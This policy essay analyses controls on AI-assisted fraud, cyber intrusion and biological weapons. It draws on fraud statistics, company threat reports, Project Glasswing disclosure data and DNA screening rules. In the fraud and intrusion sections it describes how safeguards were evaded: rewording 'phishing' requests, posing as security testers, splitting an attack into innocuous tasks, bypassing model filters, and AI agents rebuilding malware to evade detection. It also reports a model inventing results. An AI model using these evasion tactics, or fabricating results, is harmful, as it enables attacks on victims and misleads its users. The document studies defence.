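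These shares are poor measures of what AI contributes. The FBI thinks they may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote a message. But a victim may mention AI only because a fake investment scheme promised to use it. Even when a fraudster did use AI, the victim might also have fallen for a message written by a person.

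British fraud losses rose 4% to £1.28 billion in 2025. UK Finance sorts them by type of scam, not by the tools the fraudster used. For Europe, The Payments Association (2026) cites official figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent bank transfers.

Much fraud goes unreported. In England and Wales, surveys suggest that victims report fewer than one fraud in seven to the police or the national reporting centre. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true American loss in 2025 at $148 billion, about seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for AI fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it appears to have applied the same multiplier rather than used separate evidence about AI.

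Very few frauds lead to a prosecution. Britain's National Audit Office reported that 4,816 fraud offences led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2022. Surveys at the time put frauds against individuals at around four million a year. That is roughly one charge for every 800 frauds, well below the rate at which deterrence failed in the first section's example of an overloaded police force. A fraudster's chance of eventually being charged is higher than one in 800, because one fraudster may have hundreds of victims.

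Specialist detectives help, but there are few of them. British banks fund a police unit that has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, or about 50 a year. The unit estimates that it prevented £273 million of losses in 2025, so it may be good value even though it can pursue only a tiny fraction of cases.

Police can sometimes save victims' money without catching anyone. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in about 3,000 cases and stopped 66% of the $848 million at stake. It also looks for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam and warns them. HSToday reports that the FBI has reached more than 8,000 of these victims since 2024 and reduced their losses by over $500 million, an average of more than $60,000 each. Both methods depend on reaching the victim or the bank before the money has gone.

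### Why the model cannot recognise a scam

A criminal can ask a model for a friendly email about an unpaid invoice without raising suspicion, whereas a request for instructions on making a nerve agent is suspicious in itself. Anderljung and Hazell argued in 2023 that a phishing email can look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too. They also expected determined criminals to retrain a model to write phishing emails anyway.

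Later evidence supports them. When Heiding and colleagues asked for a "phishing email", most models refused, but they usually complied when the request just said "email". A stricter filter would block too much legitimate use for the misuse it prevented, because lawful business emails vastly outnumber fraudulent ones and the two often can't be told apart by their text.

An AI company can learn more from an account's behaviour over time than from a single request. A user who writes love letters under 40 names and then asks how to explain a delayed withdrawal from an investment site is much easier to judge than someone who writes a single letter.

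The companies' reports show that this sometimes works. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used its model, Claude, to help people run romance scams. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts that promoted a fake dating service to Indonesian men and had probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to commit them.

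These reports describe only the operations the companies found, so they don't show what share the companies missed. A banned fraudster can open another account or change provider. The German researchers profiled their targets and wrote the tailored emails with models on their own hardware, where no AI company could have seen the work. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it barely affects lawful users and can give the police names, payment details and links between victims.

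The recipient's email provider can also check a message, and it can see whether the sender has written before. Ordinary filters are not good enough, since the German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. A language model did better in a test by Heiding and colleagues, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are far too few to show that the false-alarm rate would be tolerable in a busy inbox.

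### Stopping the payment

Most fraudsters still need the victim's bank to send the money, however convincing the message is. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if it doesn't. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which gives them time to call the customer or the police.

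These checks work best when the victim means to pay a real person or company and the fraudster supplies a different account. Such scams include fake invoices and calls from people posing as a bank, the police or the victim's boss. They made up more than half of British losses from authorised transfers (payments that victims make themselves) in 2020, but less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to fraudsters impersonating a chief executive fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million. Voice cloning should have made this type of fraud easier, so the fall suggests that good payment controls can reduce losses even as fakes improve.

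A name check offers little protection when the victim trusts the fraudster's own account, as in a romance or investment scam. Losses from such scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Total losses from authorised transfers reached £576 million.

Britain also makes banks pay for many of these losses. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a transfer within the country. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. Having to pay half gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Victims have 13 months to claim, and firms can deduct up to £100 or refuse a customer who ignored clear warnings. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

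In the first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the annual value of these scams fell by £73 million, or 21%, from its 2023 level. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the benefits somewhat exceeded the costs.

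UK Finance's figures seem to contradict that fall, showing losses from authorised transfers rising by 19% in 2025. The two sources differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the scam happened. Many of the investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably began before the rule took effect.

But Frontier Economics' method may instead overstate the rule's effect. It collected its data in December 2025, before some victims of recent scams had noticed or reported them, so the true fall may be smaller than 21%. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The biggest improvements came at firms that had the most fraud beforehand. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, but unusually bad results often improve on their own. Firms said the rule was an important reason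 for their new controls, so it probably reduced fraud, though by an uncertain amount.

There is little sign so far that people take less care because they expect a refund, though this is one objection to the rule. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, so most can't have relied on it.

The banks mainly complain that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. UK Finance traces 66% of cases to online sources and 17% to phone networks, though the online cases are usually smaller and account for 32% of losses. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute. This is fair, because a social network that sells an advertisement to a fraudster can check the advertiser before any victim sees it. A refund also leaves the criminal with the money unless a bank freezes it in time.

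Fraud may also move to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Which?, a British consumer group, points to a sharp rise in scams using international transfers and transfers between accounts at the same bank. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to its Payment Systems Regulator roadmap.

### Phone networks and scam compounds

Telecoms companies can make it harder to fake a phone number. Since 2021 large American carriers have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature that shows how sure the company is that the caller has a right to use the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The system doesn't work on older parts of the network, and it doesn't cover WhatsApp calls or video meetings like the one at Arup. A fraudster can also rent a genuine number.

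The grades are only as reliable as the companies that assign them. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The phone company Lingo Telecom had given the calls the highest grade, although the caller ID showed someone else's number. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

Police can also pursue the people who run large fraud operations. Much investment and romance fraud comes from compounds in South-East Asia, where gangs force trafficked workers to write to victims. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be trapped in this work. Thousands left compounds on the Thai border in early 2025 after Thailand cut off electricity to the area. That October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park,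 one of the best-known compounds.

The same month, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. That sum is almost three-quarters of the losses Americans reported for 2025, so even rare cases against leaders can matter a great deal. But gangs can rebuild elsewhere, as methamphetamine producers did after losing their suppliers. AI may make this easier, since a gang that needs fewer people to write messages can work from an ordinary flat.

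### Where to put the control

For written scams, the best control in advance is outside the AI system, in banks' payment checks. A bank can see a new payee, an unusual amount and an account that empties as soon as money arrives, while the exchange with a language model may contain only a polite email. Banks are also few, easy to identify and able to pay when their checks fail. The checks work whether the fraudster used a commercial model, an open one or no AI at all. Lawful users mostly face an occasional delay, although a 72-hour delay could be a problem for someone buying a house.

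The payment check doesn't fully cover victims who send cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall once it has left an exchange. Exchanges that take money from ordinary bank accounts could apply similar delays and warnings, but they can't control a payment between two private wallets.

Voice cloning is a partial exception, because a service can check for consent without guessing what the customer will do with the voice. For example, it can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and refuse to clone the voice from an old recording. This takes an audiobook narrator a minute and stops a fraudster who has only a clip from social media. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no effective check of this kind. Fraudsters can still use open voice models, but that is a poor reason for commercial services to skip the check.

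## Computer intrusion: AI that finds and exploits software flaws

Unlike a fraudster with a cloned voice, who has to persuade somebody to pay, a hacker may not need to persuade anyone. Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let outsiders gain access. The software's maintainers fix a vulnerability with a patch, which protects only the users who install it. AI models can now find vulnerabilities, write patches and carry out most of a break-in, so controls on these models affect defenders as well as attackers.

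### Hacking laws and the people they reach

Most countries punish the break-in itself, even if the intruder takes nothing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 allows up to two years in prison for unauthorised access alone, and up to life for the worst sabotage. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers threats to damage a computer or leak its data unless the owner pays. Under both laws, whether access is a crime depends on permission. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers do much the same things as criminals.

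Few intruders face punishment. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that only about three in 1,000 reported cyber incidents in the United States led to action against the attacker. The estimate is old, relies on patchy data and mixes break-ins with online fraud, but nobody has produced a much higher one.

Investigators can often identify hackers they can't arrest. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and 12 Russian intelligence officers in 2018. None of the 17 has stood trial, because China and Russia don't hand over their own citizens. Naming hackers still makes it unsafe for them to travel abroad, and sanctions can make it illegal to pay them a ransom.

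Russia also generally tolerates ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money, as long as they leave Russian targets alone. LockBit, once the largest of these gangs, leased its software to partners who carried out the attacks. American prosecutors say it collected at least $500 million from more than 2,500 victims. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and police from nine other countries seized its servers, froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts and recovered keys that let victims unlock their files, but they announced only two arrests.

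LockBit had a new website running within five days, but many of its partners had lost confidence in it. By May, the agency reported, LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and its active partners from 194 to 69. Prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running the gang, but he remained free. In September 2025 LockBit released a new version of its software and began attacking again, so the takedown weakened it for about a year and a half. Other gangs took over some of the business, but Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransom payments still fell by about 35% in 2024.

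The threat of prison is more credible in countries that cooperate. In August 2025 an American court sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old Floridian in the hacking group Scattered Spider, to ten years. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man while investigating ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Sources told the news site KrebsOnSecurity that he was a previously convicted hacker, according to IBTimes UK's *Convicted Hacker Umbreon Arrested on Suspicion of Aiding ShinyHunters* (2026). If the sources and the police are both right, his earlier conviction didn't deter him.

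### Break-ins run by AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times reported that the hacker demanded $75,000 to $500,000 from victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write software from loose instructions. If the chance of punishment for each attack were three in 1,000, the penalty would have to cost the hacker the equivalent of more than $25 million to outweigh even a $75,000 ransom.

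People still directed that campaign closely. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which people did much less. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

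The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and had divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts, warning targets and informing the authorities. Claude hindered the operators by inventing results, such as passwords that did not work.

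Several security experts doubted this account. One called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and another complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let other companies check whether they had been attacked. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported. Others took the report more seriously. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes disagreement over how independently the AI had worked.

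The missing traces were a serious weakness, because nobody outside the company could check the 80 to 90% figure. But the general claim no longer depends on that report. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's researchers confirmed that an AI system had built and run an attack in under six hours, stealing thousands of logins with very little human help. Google also sells AI and security products, so it has its own interest in the claim, but it has no reason to support a rival's marketing.

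Other cases from 2026 suggest that attackers now need less skill and money. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reported that an amateur broke into 14 companies with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for $50.

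Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers eight months of cases. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised the group's malware, the group's AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* adds that two Chinese undergraduates ran a system that found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

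Speed makes after-the-fact enforcement much less useful to the victim. Three hours is too little time for police to open a case, and often too little for a company's staff to notice the intrusion.

### What an AI company's logs can reveal

An attacker who uses a model on a company's servers leaves a record there, as a fraudster does. Ordinary hacking tools run on the attacker's own computer, so they leave no comparable record for investigators. The company may also be able to warn a target during the attack, as Anthropic did in 2025.

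Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used its models to make hacking tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic recorded 13,873 malicious actions, or about 17 per account. These records provide a lot of evidence, although hackers can get round a ban as easily as fraudsters can.

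Logs can also point to the wrong person. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals stole an innocent company's API key, a code that lets software use a paid AI account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic also warns investigators that they can no longer infer much about who an attacker is from the attacker's skill. A sophisticated attack used to suggest that a government was responsible, but now a lone hacker can carry one out.

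But attackers still make ordinary mistakes. One French-speaking criminal with a highly automated operation exposed his server's address and several of his passwords. In *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, Ahmed (2026) also notes that AI won't cover up all of a hacker's errors. So AI may make it harder to recognise a group from its methods, but it may also give police new records to request. Those records will help most against careless people in countries that make arrests, and least against state hackers in China or Russia.

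### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

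Releasing the model to everyone would have let attackers look for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 other large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The project was an attempt to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the period before everyone else has the same capability.

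Anthropic expected that period to be short. In June, it added about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That month it also released Fable 5, a public version of its next model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 had filters that blocked security work useful to both attackers and defenders.

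Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to make sure it complied. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's filters, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could find.

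The government lifted the order at the end of June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. People who used Fable for unrelated work had also lost access for almost three weeks. If Anthropic's description of the bypass is accurate, the order did a lot of harm for very little security.

Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In August, it let business customers scan their own software with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. In October, the company combined its existing schemes into three levels of access (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Todd reports how the filters performed in Anthropic's tests on simulated attacks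 (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

| Access | Who can apply | Main use | Simulated attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | No application needed | Writing and checking code | All |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks and confirming flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests | None of 50 |
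| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Not reported |

With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The program still prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data, but at this level its main protection is knowing who the customer is. Applicants have to prove who they are and that they do security work, and Anthropic keeps records of what they do. This arrangement resembles the European licences for explosives precursors.

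OpenAI has a similar trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that these companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. This gives them considerable power over the security industry, since a firm they reject may have to compete with rivals that have a better model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, can't control access this way because it lets anyone download its model. It removed hacking material from the training data instead.

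The burden on honest users looks moderate. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Defenders who don't apply can still use the public models, but the company acknowledges that many users find Fable's filters too broad.

### How many flaws got fixed

Organisations around the world had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

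Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it, and volunteers often maintain open-source software. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in such software and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results damning.

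The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic also counts patches from maintainers who never replied to its reports, which brings the total to 629. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded an earlier count in May that can be compared with the 629.

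| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Remaining | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number awaiting a patch tripled. Each month between the two dates, maintainers received about 650 reports and issued about 100 patches. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic stopped looking for flaws today.

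Some of the backlog doesn't need a patch, because the reports are wrong or the flaws are harmless. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received from one Anthropic scanner. They had rejected 19, rated six as minor and were still assessing the other nine. Sorting good reports from bad ones takes time that maintainers could spend writing patches.

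Large companies may have done much better, but there is little public evidence. Todd writes that Glasswing's partners reported finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Only some partners answered the survey, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be partly right, since attackers prefer flaws that are easy to reach and profitable to use. But Anthropic normally keeps a flaw's details secret for a time so that maintainers can fix it first, and if this worked, it would also keep the rate of exploitation low.

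The head start therefore seems to have helped well-staffed software makers more than volunteers. It did some good, because maintainers patched hundreds of flaws that attackers with a similar model might have found. But thousands of reports were still open in November, seven months into a period that Anthropic expected to be short.

### The PHP emergency

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. A leak in October 2026 gave defenders almost no time to respond. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

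Word of the flaws had got out early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the details and strike before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

The feared wave of attacks did not arrive that month. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The successful attacks on the decoys show that the danger was real. The alarm may have prevented worse attacks by getting website owners to install the fixes within days instead of months. Some intruders may have broken in quietly and waited, so the absence of reports in the first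 week is only moderately reassuring.

### Broad access or more time for repair

One reading of this evidence is that defenders gain most from broad access to these models. A software maker can scan its code before release, and one patch can protect millions of users, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. When Anthropic researchers worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, an earlier Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equivalent to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Every month of restricted access leaves flaws like these in the software of organisations that no AI company has approved for access.

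The opposing view is that repair is too slow for broad access to be safe. An attacker needs only one flaw that a victim hasn't fixed, and can use it as soon as a model finds it. The victim has to wait for a maintainer to read the report, write a patch and test it, and then has to install it. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they can't easily update, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

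Each view fits some software better than other software. Firefox has paid engineers and updates itself on most people's computers, so its users gain from almost any tool that finds flaws sooner. A better tool mainly helps attackers when the target is an old hospital system that nobody maintains. A general rule has to cover both cases. This favours giving everyone tools that return only a patch or a warning, and limiting direct use of the model to people whose identity and work have been checked.

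Staged access gives maintainers time, but the record so far suggests that they lack the people to use it. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It has committed $139 million through Glasswing and a later open-source fund, but $135 million of that is credit for using its own models. Only the remaining $4 million could pay maintainers to read the reports.

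## Biological weapons: DNA orders and AI assistance

A contagious disease would keep spreading after the police had arrested the person who released it, and nobody could recall it the way a maintainer can eventually patch a flawed program. It could also kill far more people than a shooting or a bomb. Some potential attackers expect to die, so the threat of prison means little to them.

Legislators have almost no room to compensate with harsher sentences. Developing a biological weapon can already bring life imprisonment in the United States, and in 2004 Congress set a minimum of 25 years for making the smallpox virus without permission. That law was also badly drafted. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), its definition of the virus arguably covered the much safer one used in the vaccine, and companies that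 make DNA feared that filling an ordinary order could involve them in a serious crime.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had unusually good evidence for a biological attack, including envelopes, postmarks and the spores. The FBI conducted more than 10,000 interviews and spent about 600,000 hours on the case, but nobody stood trial.

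For years investigators focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at an Army research institute in Maryland. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest". Agents followed him openly, and he lost his job. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million and then cleared him.

By that time the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute. Genetic tests had linked the spores in the letters to a flask in his care, though other scientists also had access to its contents. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the attacks, and named him the sole culprit.

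A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It found the results consistent with the FBI's account but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone, and it did have other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory shortly before each mailing. A jury might well have convicted him, but no defence lawyer ever tested the case in court.

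Everyone knew that the letters were an attack, but a biological attack can also be mistaken for an ordinary outbreak. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars, and health officials decided that careless food handlers were the likely cause. The truth came out a year later only because the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers. A contagious disease could be even harder to trace, since the first patients may fall ill far from where someone released it. Governments still disagree about how the Covid-19 pandemic began.

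If the FBI was right about Ivins, the best opportunity to prevent the attack was at the laboratory. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him from secret work, but the Army had not learned of it. Checks on customers buying biological materials would not have stopped him, because he already had the anthrax. Such checks target people outside these laboratories, who have to get their materials from someone else.

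### How a company checks a DNA order

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company that will make it. Vaccine developers and crop scientists routinely buy synthetic DNA this way. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that they could build a working virus from purchased DNA and a published sequence, without a sample of the virus. DNA suppliers have been an obvious place to guard against misuse ever since.

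A careful supplier handles an order in four steps, which Epstein and colleagues trace back to industry rules from 2009:

1. It checks the customer's name, institution and address, compares them with government lists of banned buyers, and looks for warning signs.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert reviews it. The expert can accept the order, ask what the customer wants it for, or reject it.
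4. If doubts remain, the company refuses the order and can contact the FBI. It keeps its records for eight years, because American prosecutors have that long to charge someone with illegally possessing a biological agent.

These records could also help the police after an attack by giving them a list of people who had bought related material.

Companies began checking DNA orders voluntarily, partly to show governments what sensible rules would look like. They gained another reason in 2006, when a Guardian reporter had a short, harmless piece of a dangerous virus's DNA delivered to a house in London. In 2009, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common checks.

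Human review is the expensive part of checking a DNA order. Earlier in 2009, two of the biggest manufacturers had proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a list of worrying sequences that they would choose and keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Other experts criticised the plan, and the manufacturers dropped it within a few months. The price of DNA has kept falling, so an expert's time has become a larger share of the cost of a checked order.

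Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. The consortium's members include BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, although China has no national rules on screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

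That second aim looks achievable. Most orders don't resemble anything dangerous, and their buyers hardly notice the check. Companies do worry about revealing their work, since an order can contain a trade secret. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), deals with this by encrypting both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them.

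Research published in 2025 found that screening tools missed some proteins designed with AI, and vendors updated their tools in response. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a method Google DeepMind has since developed to mark the proteins that its AI tools design. An attacker would avoid a tool that added the mark, so the mark's main use is probably to help suppliers approve legitimate orders with more confidence.

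### American, British and European rules

Governments relied on voluntary screening for most of this period, and in late 2026 they were still moving away from it.

| | Status | Whom the rules cover | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to federal grants |
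| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody is obliged to follow it | None |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual worldwide revenue |

The Biden administration tied federal research money to the screening of DNA orders in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. The new version came 15 months late. Under the old rules, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. Now NIST, the federal standards agency, will test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

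The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, with limited exceptions, new machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Unlike most attackers, the university has a lot to lose, so it has good reason to supervise its laboratories.

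The main weakness is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers may screen all customers instead of running two systems, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

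Scientists interviewed by Science magazine mostly welcomed the policy (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped it would push suppliers to screen every customer. He also expected it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

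Bills in both chambers of Congress would close the gap by covering the whole market. The industry largely supports this because firms that screen orders currently have to compete with firms that skip the expense. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large firms can absorb the cost more easily than small competitors, so their support doesn't prove that a rule is good, but free screening software reduces that worry.

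An American law would also force many foreign suppliers to comply or lose their biggest market, because buyers in the United States account for an estimated 30 to 40% of worldwide purchases, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Britain has less leverage. In August, its ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, but a British rule could have only a limited effect without similar rules elsewhere, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

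### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

Anderljung and Hazell point out that controls on chemical weapons focus on materials and have done much less to restrict information. One reason is that a beginner can read the facts in a textbook without learning how to use them. An AI model might help a beginner more, because it can answer follow-up questions and explain why an experiment failed.

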